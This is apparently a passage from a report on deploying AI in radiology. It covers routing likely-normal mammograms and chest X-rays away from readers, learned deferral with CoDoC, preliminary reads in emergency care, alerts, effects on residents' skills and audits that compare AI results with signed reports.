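Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 7%. To correct for the radiologists' choices, the researchers weighted the data by the AI's prediction and by which radiologists read the case, giving most weight to readers who used both viewers. The difference then rose to 17.6%. An increase makes sense, since the AI group had more of the easy cases. But the method can't correct for choices the data don't record, such as a radiologist glancing at a difficult image and then opening it in the other viewer. In a placebo analysis, where there should have been no effect, the difference was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate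 bias.

### How many cancers hid behind the "normal" tag

PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the tagged examinations. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had the tag, and 20 of them (one in 95) had cancer. Across the whole AI group, about one recall in seven led to a cancer diagnosis. In a simulation where every tagged examination was reported as normal without being read, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15% lower, and the reading workload fell by more than half.

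That is a serious argument for leaving these examinations unread. Its weakness is that the count of 20 includes only cancers the radiologists noticed. They knew about the tag and spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert.

The control group allows a rough check:

| Examinations the AI rated "normal" | Number | Cancers found | Rate |
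|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Control group | 107,164 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers among its tagged examinations, not 20. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer may have distorted them. But one would expect this pattern if the tag made radiologists look less carefully. If so, a programme that counts its AI's misses from the cancers radiologists find in tagged examinations will undercount those misses.

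### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how well human readers do at each score. If they are no better than the AI on some kind of case, sending them those cases gains nothing. *Learned deferral* uses past cases to work out which new ones are worth having a human read.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built such a system, called CoDoC. It works with an existing AI product without modifying or retraining it. It learns from past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer, for example from a biopsy. For a new patient, it uses only the AI's score, not the image, the patient's age or a clinician's opinion. CoDoC therefore chooses a reader before any clinician has looked at the case, and doesn't arbitrate between conflicting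 readings.

For each score, the system estimates what would happen to overall sensitivity and specificity if the clinicians decided those cases instead of the AI:

clinicians' advantage = λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (change in specificity)

The hospital sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much it values sensitivity over specificity. If the advantage is above zero, the case goes to the clinicians. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

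Suppose the AI calls a case positive at a score of 50 or more, and λ is 0.5. With invented figures, the rule might work like this:

| AI score | AI's answer | Change in sensitivity if clinicians decide | Change in specificity if clinicians decide | Advantage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Negative | +0.2 points | −3.0 points | −1.4 | AI |
| 40–49 | Negative | +4.0 points | −1.0 points | +1.5 | Clinicians |
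| 50–60 | Positive | −1.0 points | +3.0 points | +1.0 | Clinicians |
| 90–100 | Positive | −5.0 points | +0.5 points | −2.25 | AI |

The AI calls every patient with a score below 50 healthy, so clinicians who read these cases can only raise sensitivity and lower specificity. At scores of 50 or above, where the AI calls every patient diseased, clinicians can only do the reverse. Sending a patient to clinicians changes the result only if they disagree with the AI.

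Cancers are rare, so a hospital may have only a few past cases at any one score. CoDoC deals with this by smoothing, where each past case also counts a little towards nearby scores. A simpler method searches for the pair of thresholds that did best on past cases, but with little data, many pairs can do equally well. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but smoothing did better on a small one.

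Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. The original double reading, with arbitration, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. At one setting, CoDoC reached 68.3% and 96.9%, and the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The drop in false positives is given as 25% in the abstract, but is about 21% when calculated from these specificities. If each deferred case took about 2.1 readings, roughly two thirds of the women would have had no human reader. The AI alone would have decided to recall some of them.

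Deferral doesn't always help. The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial products that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using images from Dhaka in Bangladesh. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them, but gave no gain for the two most accurate. They then fitted a more flexible rule to the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage, and it still barely beat the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own data before it builds a deferral system.

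### When past readings stop being a guide

CoDoC learns from clinicians' accuracy on past cases, so its routing is right only while that accuracy holds. In the English data, it improved the sensitivity or specificity of every individual reader, including those it had not learned from. The AI was less accurate at a US centre whose patients were new to it. CoDoC still did better there than either the AI or the single human reader, but it needed local cases to learn from. The full local dataset had 8,783 cases, including 139 with cancer.

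Deferral can also change the way people read. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians read independently of the AI. In practice, a radiologist would soon notice that the AI defers the cases on which it is unreliable, and that the easy normal cases no longer arrive. That might make them more careful, or more ready to recall patients. Past readings can't show which. Google DeepMind (2023), whose staff helped to develop CoDoC, describes the setting of the research as "hypothetical".

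A less obvious problem is that once the AI decides the low-scoring cases alone, nobody records what a clinician would have said about them. If clinicians later become better than the AI at reading cases with those scores, perhaps because the hospital has bought new X-ray machines, CoDoC's data won't show it.

### Normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Standalone reporting is the most extreme form of routing for likely normal cases, because no radiologist reads them. Whether a hospital is allowed to do this depends on where it is.

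Oxipit's approved product, ChestLink, may have a competitor in Europe. AuntMinnie's *Lunit updates chest x-ray software, secures CE mark* describes another CE-certified product, INSIGHT CXR4, with "autoreporting" for X-rays that the AI classifies as normal with high confidence. "Autoreporting" could mean a final report or a draft that someone still has to sign, so a buyer should check the intended use. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that Vara received CE certification in September 2026 for standalone reports on normal breast screening examinations, a use that PRAIM only simulated. The certification is valid in 32 European countries.

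Nash and colleagues add that data protection law in the United Kingdom lets patients opt out of a fully automated diagnosis. A hospital would therefore need a second route for those patients even if the rule that a human must sign were dropped. In the United States, DeepHealth's product is only a detection aid. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Aidoc's First Read would cover more than 100 findings, but the product still has no clearance.

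Some autonomous reporting has been authorised, but Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) note in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* that it is not yet in large-scale use. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment.

The studies that Nash and colleagues cite put the miss rate below 1% of abnormal X-rays. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 10% are abnormal. (*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for preventive chest X-rays.) At 99% sensitivity, the AI would report 10 of the 1,000 abnormal X-rays as normal. At the cited studies' specificities of 28% to 67%, it would also correctly clear between 2,520 and 6,030 healthy ones, so roughly one in 250 to one in 600 of its "normal" reports would be wrong.

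How much harm this does depends on what the AI missed, which could be an old scar or an early tumour. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* gives Oxipit's own figures of 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors in more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites. At 99% sensitivity, the software missed some abnormal X-rays, so somebody must have judged that those misses didn't matter, and a buyer should ask who did so and how.

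The miss rate also depends on the definition of "normal", which varies between studies. Some count any chronic change as abnormal, while others allow minor findings. A correct "normal" result can still mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Software that only analyses the image won't suggest one, though a radiologist who reads the request form might.

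Radiology staff might never look at an image that the AI has reported alone. ChestLink gives the department daily summaries of these cases. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit also tests the software on a clinic's own X-rays and evaluates it again after installation, but both checks happen before the software runs autonomously. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the treating doctor can ask a radiologist to review the image. This helps only if the doctor doubts the report, and doctors have little reason to doubt a report of normal findings.

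### Auditing the cases that nobody read

The main weakness of all these arrangements is that when the AI wrongly scores a cancer as low risk, routing removes a reader who might have caught it. Without a second opinion, there is no disagreement to arbitrate, so the error doesn't appear in the arbitration figures and the department can't tell whether it has many such errors or none.

Nash and colleagues point out that the usual discrepancy audits stop working once radiologists no longer read the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal, and that staff seldom report adverse events involving medical devices. They propose a sampling audit, in which radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays.

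An audit sample has to be large enough to contain errors. If one in 250 "normal" chest X-ray readings is wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about four errors, enough to notice a serious problem. As a rule of thumb, if an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, so a clean audit of 300 X-rays rules out only rates above 1%.

In breast screening, random samples are much less useful. At the rates found in PRAIM, 1,000 tagged examinations would most likely contain no detectable cancer. A programme can read a larger share of the cases just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and scale up the results. If it reads one in four of those cases and finds three cancers, it can estimate that the whole group contains about 12. It should also link its AI scores to the cancer registry, as the MASAI researchers did with their screening results,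 and count interval cancers separately among women with low scores. This takes years, but it also finds cancers that the auditors would have missed.

Auditors will miss some of the abnormal X-rays that an AI calls normal, because these are likely to be the faint ones and because human and AI errors overlap. An audit that finds four errors should therefore be read as finding "at least four". It will find fewer still if the auditors know that the AI called the X-rays normal, as the 16-second readings in PRAIM suggest, so the sample should be mixed into ordinary reading lists with the AI result hidden. Nash and colleagues recommend giving radiologists some normal X-rays so that they don't lose their sense of what normal looks like. They also suggest that trainees could report cases the AI has called normal. One scheme could serve all these purposes if a senior radiologist checks the trainees'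 findings. It would also supply the paired readings that a system like CoDoC needs to stay up to date.

An audit protects few individual patients, since a 5% sample can catch at most 5% of the errors. It helps those few only if someone reads the image within days and has the authority to call the patient back. Its main use is in deciding when to send all cases back to human readers. The department should agree beforehand on how many errors would trigger this, because agreeing is much harder after the errors have turned up.

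A hospital where AI reports 50,000 normal X-rays a year would need staff to read 2,500 of them for a 5% audit, or about ten every working day. That is a small fraction of the work saved, but Beger and colleagues write that most radiology departments don't have the people or systems to monitor their AI properly even now. A department that can't staff the audit should keep a human reader on every case.

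## Preliminary and resident reads in emergency care

At night, whoever is on the rota usually reads an emergency scan first, and clinicians treat the patient based on that reading hours before an attending sees the images. Adding AI can change which reading they act on and who needs to be called when that reading is wrong.

### From the overnight read to the morning call

Suppose a man with stomach pain has a CT scan at 2 a.m. The resident's wording can determine what happens next. He goes home if the resident writes "no appendicitis", but probably stays in hospital until a surgeon has examined him if the resident writes "appendix not seen, appendicitis not excluded". A resident who hedges every report will rarely be clearly wrong, but gives the emergency doctor little to act on.

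If the attending's final report the next morning differs from the preliminary one, somebody has to judge how much the difference matters and tell the people who acted on the preliminary report. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large hospital in Seoul does this. The attending enters both minor and critical differences in a system that texts the doctors on call, and also phones a liaison doctor about the critical ones. In both cases, a doctor then phones the patient.

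Between January 2013 and January 2021, the hospital recalled 759 of 171,419 emergency patients (0.4%) because an attending had changed a resident's reading of a CT or MRI scan after the patient went home. Son and colleagues could follow 686 of them. Of these, 147 needed admission and 41 had an adverse outcome, which was a delayed operation in 40 cases. None died in hospital within 30 days. The median gap between the two reports was nine hours, and patients whose final report took longer than that were more likely to need admission.

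Corrections to a resident's reading often arrive after the patient has left the emergency department. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, asked emergency physicians at a Toronto teaching hospital to log every change to a resident's reading that they thought clinically important. They logged 28 in six months. The corrections took a median of 4.8 hours, and one took two days. By then, 19 of the 28 patients had left the department, though the physicians reached all 19 by phone. Friedman and colleagues recommend checking a patient's phone number before discharge and warning the patient that someone may call in the next day or so.

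### How often the readings differ

In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) compared 993 overnight CT and MRI reports from Nottingham with the next morning's review by consultants, the British equivalent of attendings. The consultants changed 144 reports. In 56 of these, or two or three cases a night, the change could have altered treatment. In four fifths of those 56, the resident hadn't mentioned the finding. More senior residents did no better than junior ones, perhaps because they took harder cases or hedged less.

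In many hospitals, no resident is available for plain X-rays and the emergency doctor reads them alone. Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty (2019), in *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, reviewed three years of such readings at a hospital in West Virginia. The grading scale for discrepancies runs from 1 (no action) through 2 (a phone call to the patient or pharmacy) and 3 (the patient must return) to 4 (a risk of serious harm). Among 16,111 X-rays there were 1,044 discrepancies, but only about 18 were grade 3 and two, both missed pneumothoraxes, were grade 4.

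| Hospital | First reader | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham | Resident (CT, MRI) | Any change by the consultant | 14.5% |
| Nottingham | Resident (CT, MRI) | A change that could have altered treatment | 5.6% |
| Seoul | Resident (CT, MRI) | A call to a patient who had gone home | 0.4% |
| Toronto | Resident (all imaging) | A change that an emergency physician logged as important | 0.15% |
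| West Virginia | Emergency physician (X-ray) | Any disagreement with the radiologist | 6.5% |
| West Virginia | Emergency physician (X-ray) | A phone call, a return or a serious risk | 1.6% |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in what each hospital counted. The Seoul figure leaves out patients who were still in hospital when the attending found the error, and the Toronto figure depends on doctors remembering to fill in a log. A hospital that changed its definition in the same year it introduced AI could easily report a tenfold improvement due to the new definition alone.

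Other departments have reported much worse results. In *An Evaluation of the Quality of Plain Radiograph Interpretations by Radiology Trainees*, the discrepancy rate was 25% for ordinary X-rays and 42% for those taken with a mobile machine, and the missed findings included pneumonia and pneumothorax. All these rates may be too low, because an attending who reads the resident's report along with the scan can anchor on the resident's interpretation.

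On the West Virginia scale, the grade for missing an infiltrate (a hazy patch in the lung that may be pneumonia) depends on whether the patient received antibiotics. The error is grade 1 if the emergency doctor had already prescribed them because the patient was feverish, and grade 2 if the patient went home without them. The grade is useful for deciding whom to phone, but it doesn't measure how well the doctor read the X-ray. A department that wants to compare its doctors with an AI system has to record the reading error separately.

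Infiltrates were the most common miss in West Virginia, at 23% of 695 missed findings, and they also made up a third of the 262 false alarms. Tranovich and colleagues cite an earlier study of 817 chest X-rays that emergency physicians had read as definite or possible pneumonia. Radiologists agreed on 52%, called 21% normal and read the rest as something else. The 52% is not a measure of the emergency physicians' accuracy, because they had examined the patients and radiologists also disagree with one another about pneumonia.

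Petts and Neep's *Championing change* gives figures for bone X-rays that are easier to compare with an AI product's. Across 838 examinations at an Australian emergency department, the referring clinicians had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%, measured against the radiologist's report.

### AI on the screen before the first human read

Fracture detection is an obvious use of AI for emergency doctors who read alone, because missed fractures are common and commercial products are accurate. *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training* reports that four radiology residents found 58% of fractures without AI and 77% with it, with little change in specificity. The gain was largest for the least experienced and very small for the most experienced.

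Gains in live care have been smaller. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) turned on an AI product every second day at a children's emergency department in Leipzig. Junior surgical residents read the X-rays out of hours, and at least two paediatric radiologists reviewed every case the next day. The radiologists revised 8.6% of 405 diagnoses made without AI and 5.7% of 262 made with it. These revisions led to a real change in treatment for eight patients without AI and one with it. Both differences could be due to chance (the risk ratio for revisions was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.19). The residents asked for senior help about as often with AI as without it, and patients stayed about as long.

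Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a larger trial would be worth the effort. They may be right for a university hospital whose daily review corrects most errors within a day. A small hospital that takes several days to report its X-rays has more to gain, but the Leipzig results don't show how much.

Readers may not use an AI that is available to them. At a hospital in Budapest, residents read trauma X-rays first and specialists verified the reports. Once the AI was introduced, both could choose to look at its results. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) found that the reports caught 89% of fractures before the AI arrived and 90% afterwards. In the second period, the AI alone caught 93.5%, including 57 fractures that the reports missed. Signed reports don't show whether the radiologists looked at those 57 marks and dismissed them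 or never opened them, and each problem would need a different remedy.

In England, NICE, which advises the health service on new technology, has issued early guidance on AI products for detecting fractures (NICE, 2025). According to pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE*, urgent care services may use four of these products for two years while evidence accumulates. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, a protocol from August 2026, describes a trial that should supply some of that evidence. Four NHS trusts will switch the AI on and off month by month and count "inappropriate healthcare contacts", such as needless referrals to a fracture clinic.

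Even when the AI result is on the screen from the start, the preliminary result is whatever the doctor writes down, with the AI's mark as one of the things they considered. If the attending changes the reading in the morning, the treating doctor needs to know, and so does the patient if they have gone home. The resident should also be told, so they can learn which marks to distrust.

The attending also needs to know whether the AI was running, because a resident who agrees with a result already on the screen hasn't confirmed it independently. In Leipzig, server and network faults kept the AI off for about 16 days.

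### AI revealed after the resident commits

Alternatively, the software can hide its result until the resident has recorded an answer. Residents seem more willing to revise after seeing it than the veterinary radiologists in the dog X-ray experiment, who rarely did. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten residents graded mammograms for suspicion of cancer, then saw the AI output and could revise. They changed the grade in 9.7% of readings, and their sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 82.3% without more errors on negative cases. The study used an expert panel rather than biopsies as its reference, so the gain may partly reflect closer agreement with experts about unconfirmed cancers.

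This arrangement creates two resident answers, and the hospital has to decide which is the preliminary result. If the first answer goes to the emergency department immediately, it is the preliminary result, because someone may act on it within a minute. Any revision then needs the same phone call as a correction from the attending. It is simpler to hold the first answer until the resident has seen the AI's, so that only the revised answer leaves the radiology department and the first stays in the log for teaching and audit. The hold needs a time limit of, say, five minutes, after which the resident's answer should go out without the AI's. If a late AI result contradicts that answer, it should go to the resident as a new event that needs a response.

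Some residents will still disagree with the AI after seeing its reading. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, junior residents and the AI disagreed in 838 readings, and the AI was right in 560 (67%). When consultants disagreed with the AI, it was right 55% of the time. Always siding with the AI over a junior resident would therefore be right more often than always siding with the resident, but it would also overturn 278 correct readings. For emergency scans, calling the attending is better if the answer would change the patient's care that night. Other disagreements can wait until morning if the preliminary report mentions them.

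### Alerts that go straight to the treating team

An alert can also bypass the radiology department, and stroke is the best-known case. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a specialist may be able to pull it out, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Software such as Viz.ai's, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks the CT scan of the brain's arteries and sends an alert to the stroke specialist's phone. The specialist can view the images there and start assembling the team before a radiologist has read the scan.

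When triage software alerts a specialist, the preliminary read is the specialist's own look at the images. The alert is only a reason to look. The read needs a timed entry in the record, even if it is one line, because people are acting on it. If the specialist starts treatment without looking at the images, the AI's flag becomes the preliminary read, and triage software is not cleared for that use.

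Corrections are harder to deliver than in the ordinary workflow. Suppose the radiologist reads the scan 20 minutes later and sees no blockage. By then the stroke specialist, the team on its way in and perhaps another hospital preparing to receive the patient are all acting on the alert, so phoning the emergency doctor isn't enough. The radiologist needs to see who received the alert.

The opposite error, trusting the absence of an alert, is easier to overlook. If no alert arrives, there may be no blockage, but the AI may also have missed one or never received the scan. A team used to alerts may start to wait for them. The protocol should state that the absence of an alert is not a negative result, and that a radiologist who finds a blockage without an alert must call the specialist directly.

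How many of a team's alerts are false depends heavily on how rare the condition is. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports on an AI system that ran silently on 23,251 chest X-rays from an emergency department over three months in 2023. The system took a median of 10.6 seconds, while the radiologist's report took 3.3 hours. Its specificity was 93.3%, but fewer than 3% of the X-rays seem to have shown a rib fracture, so only 24.2% of its positive results were correct. If the system had sent alerts, the team would have received about 21 a day, of which about 16 would have been false, and few teams would still be reading them after a month. Some of the alerts counted as false may have been real fractures that the radiologists missed, since their reports were the standard.

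The AI's speed advantage is also easy to overestimate, because the software has a head start only if nobody has opened the scan yet. In the pulmonary embolism study described below, for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the AI's alerts arrived after they had opened the case. The mean time from ordering the scan to the diagnosis was 3.6 hours before the AI was introduced and 3.7 hours afterwards. Before a hospital sends alerts to treating teams, it should measure how often the alerts would arrive ahead of a human reader.

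### AI drafts that a junior edits

When AI drafts the report, the resident edits it instead of writing it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, tested this prospectively on chest X-rays at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned six junior radiologists to write reports alone or from a draft by Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model based on one from DeepSeek. For each of 297 patients, one junior from each group wrote a report without seeing the other's. A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised the reports before the hospital released a result.

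Juniors who started from AI drafts took an average of 119 seconds per report, compared with 147 seconds without drafts, a reduction of 18.5%. Five experienced radiologists rated the reports' quality on a five-point scale, giving an average of 4.37 with drafts and 4.11 without. In 53% of cases, at least three of the five preferred the report that had started from a draft. The drafts needed the juniors' editing, because at least three of the radiologists preferred the unedited draft to the unaided junior's report in only 30% of cases.

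The most important result for an emergency department appears only in the paper's discussion. Juniors with AI drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of patients, while juniors without them diagnosed it in 36.4% of the same patients, a difference of about 56 diagnoses. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI made the juniors more confident, so that "possible bilateral bronchitis" became "bilateral bronchitis". But they didn't check the diagnoses against CT or the patients' later course, so the extra diagnoses could be pneumonias that the other juniors missed or false positives caused by the drafts. Each group also had only three juniors, so one person with a low threshold for diagnosing pneumonia could account for much of the difference.

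More definite wording isn't necessarily better. When a junior radiologist writes "possible", the emergency doctor knows to weigh the X-ray against the patient's symptoms, and the senior radiologist knows where to look closely. If the certainty comes from the draft rather than from the junior, both lose a sign that the junior was unsure.

In this arrangement, the preliminary result should be the version the junior has edited and released. That works only if nobody outside radiology can open the draft before then. Otherwise, someone has to pass on every finding the junior adds or deletes as a correction, and no department could keep up with that. After release, the senior's changes go to the treating doctor in the usual way. Keeping the original draft also helps, because the senior can then see whether the junior added "pneumonia" or it was already there.

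### Five years of alerts for pulmonary embolism

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, January 2026) examines what happens when radiologists work with the same AI for years. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at eight sites of one health system, where 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detected an embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the reading list and showed an orange alert with a heat map.

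The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The rarity of embolisms could explain this gap, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take it to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily. Only about one scan in ten shows an embolism, so if the AI were guessing, a radiologist who never looked at its results would still agree with around 90% of the negative ones but only around 10% of the positive ones. The 84% is therefore further above chance than the 97%. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, with the AI alone calling an embolism in 1.7% of scans and the radiologist alone in 1.6%.

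The more interesting result is the fall in rejected positives, from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Learning and growing deference would both produce that fall, but they have very different consequences for patients, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 88 show a real embolism and 12 don't:

| Flags that radiologists reject | Year one | Year two, if they learned | Year two, if they deferred |
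|---|---|---|---|
| Real embolisms (of 88) | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| False flags (of 12) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Radiologists who learned find nearly all the embolisms and catch most of the false flags. Those who deferred let eight false flags through instead of two, and those patients get blood thinners they don't need, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

To fill in this table with real numbers, a hospital would have experts reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI result or the original report. It would then check whether the rejection rate fell for false flags as well as true ones. With less effort, it could also run the audit described earlier, in which radiologists record their own answer on a sample of scans before seeing the AI's, and track whether radiologists open the AI's evidence. The typical radiologist in the study moved the cursor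 over the AI's key image for only 32% of alerts. If radiologists accept more flags without looking at that image as the years pass, that would suggest they are deferring to the AI.

The published data offer only weak evidence against the idea that radiologists in general increasingly deferred to the AI. They continued to diagnose an embolism in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI classified as negative, and the most sceptical radiologists became more sceptical again after the second year.

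The diagnosis rate is a third clue, but it is harder to interpret. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so if radiologists had simply begun to accept flags that they used to reject, diagnoses should have risen by about two per 100 scans. The rate showed no clear change, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of that size. The AI's flags may also have become more accurate, which would reduce rejections without any change in the radiologists. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues write that the software's core function stayed the same while its interface changed.

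Follow-up scans don't establish whether the radiologist or the AI was right either. Among patients scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan was negative in 65% and positive in 31%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. They had come back because they were still unwell, and some of the embolisms on the second scan could have been new.

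The study also doesn't measure the AI's effect on preliminary reads. Residents or fellows read some of the scans first, but the analysis compares the AI only with the attending's signed diagnosis. If a resident accepted a false positive from the AI at midnight and the attending corrected it at 8 a.m., the patient may have been treated unnecessarily for eight hours, yet the case would be counted as one where the attending rightly disagreed with the AI.

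### What AI does to residents' learning

A resident who reads better with AI may not have learned anything. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three problems: deskilling, where doctors lose an ability they already have; never-skilling, where they don't develop an ability because AI does the work that would have built it; and mis-skilling, where they absorb the AI's errors. Residents are most exposed to never-skilling, which researchers can't detect if they only measure accuracy with the AI switched on.

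AI has done well as a teaching aid in small trials. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised study in which 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound scans. Average scores afterwards were 38 out of 100 with self-study, 52 with AI assistance and 54 with expert teaching. An 18-month multicentre randomised trial on thyroid nodules also found AI-assisted training better than conventional training. But results depend on the task. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* cites one study in which AI training improved medical students' detection of hip fractures and another in which it made no significant difference for chest X-rays. Students practised on 100 cases in the hip fracture study but only 15 in the chest X-ray study.

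Those were training courses. The only direct evidence on how routine use of AI at work affects skill comes from outside radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who use colonoscopy to look for growths called adenomas. In the three months before they began to use AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Still, if three months of using AI can weaken experts' skills, it is reasonable to worry about residents who have never read without it.

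In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) studied how far residents follow an AI that is wrong. Eight residents in Brescia scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 18. They scored some images without AI, some with AI available on request, and some with the AI score already showing. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed more with one another. When the AI was wrong by more than three points, they mostly noticed, and their error stayed below three points on average. When it was wrong by between two and three points, their errors grew almost in step with the AI's.

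Savardi and colleagues call the residents resilient, which is fair for gross errors. But a resident who catches only gross errors is a poor check on an AI whose mistakes are mostly moderate. The study didn't test the residents without AI afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether they had gained or lost skill. The residents said that in clinical practice they would prefer to see the AI's answer after forming their own.

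That preference is a good argument for having residents commit to a reading before seeing the AI's. They practice searching the whole image, then get immediate feedback on what they missed, which a busy attending may not have time to give. The attending gets a reading that the AI hasn't influenced, and the department gets a log of how each resident reads unaided. The argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence, because none of these studies trained one group of residents to commit first and another with AI on from the start, and then tested both without AI. For most chest X-rays and suspected fractures, a minute's delay does no harm.

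Having residents read scans before they see the AI result doesn't suit every case. A resident can't read a stroke scan blinded if the specialist is already on the phone about the alert, and nobody should hide an alert for a suspected large pneumothorax for the sake of training. For those few conditions, the alert should go out immediately and the resident can practise on past cases. Departments that can't hide the AI result could copy the Leipzig schedule and switch the AI off on alternate days for the less urgent X-rays. Residents would then regularly read without it, and their discrepancy rate on those days would show whether their unaided reading was improving or declining.

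## Comparing AI results with signed reports

A hospital can also hide the AI result until the radiologist has signed the report, and then compare the two to look for missed findings. The radiologist can't anchor on a result they haven't seen, and most reports need no further work. But corrections come late, when doctors may already have acted on the report and the patient may have gone home.

### From mismatch to phone call

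The procedure has five steps:

1. The AI analyses each scan and stores its result where clinicians can't see it.
2. When a radiologist signs the report, text software extracts the finding from it, such as whether it mentions bleeding in the head.
3. A program matches the report to the AI result and lists the scans where the AI found something that the report doesn't mention.
4. A reviewer looks at the images, the report and any earlier scans.
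5. If the radiologist missed something that matters, the department issues an addendum and phones the treating doctor.

Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, did this with past scans at a trauma centre in Melbourne. Text software sorted the reports of 2,916 head CT scans, and the AI then checked the scans whose reports mentioned no bleeding. It flagged 20, which a neuroradiologist reviewed:

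| What the review found | Scans |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 10 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Bleed already described in a separate report | 2 |
| Bleed expected after surgery | 3 |
| Unreported bleed | 4 |

That is five reviews for each unreported bleed. In two of the four patients, a later scan had already shown that the bleed was gone. Counting only the other two patients gives ten reviews for each bleed. The hospital issued addenda, and the emergency department contacted those two patients, neither of whom had lasting harm.

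The hospital does about 20,000 head CTs a year. At the same rates, a permanent check would require about 137 reviews a year, or fewer than three a week. If each review took five minutes, they would take about 11 hours a year in total. The check would find about 27 unreported bleeds a year, half of them in patients with no later scan. But that estimate is based on only four misses, and the real number of bleeds found could easily be less than half or more than double that.

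### How many reviews it takes to find a miss

Other studies have found very different ratios. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers CT scans that doctors ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* covers heart scans, on which an embolism would be an incidental finding. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, audited several findings at an NHS trust near Birmingham. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, checked chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

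| Finding | Scans compared | AI-only mismatches | Confirmed misses | Reviews per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected pulmonary embolism | 3,316 | 62 | 60 | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism on heart CT | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| Bleeding in the head, Melbourne | 2,916 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Pulmonary embolism, NHS trust | 2,131 | 52 | 6 | 9 |
| Lung nodules on CT, NHS trust | 3,142 | 109 | 10 | 11 |
| Rib fractures on X-ray, NHS trust | 9,864 | 36 | 2 | 18 |
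| Several findings on chest X-ray, Netherlands | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |

(The 62 comes from adding the 60 embolisms that only the AI found to its two false positives.)

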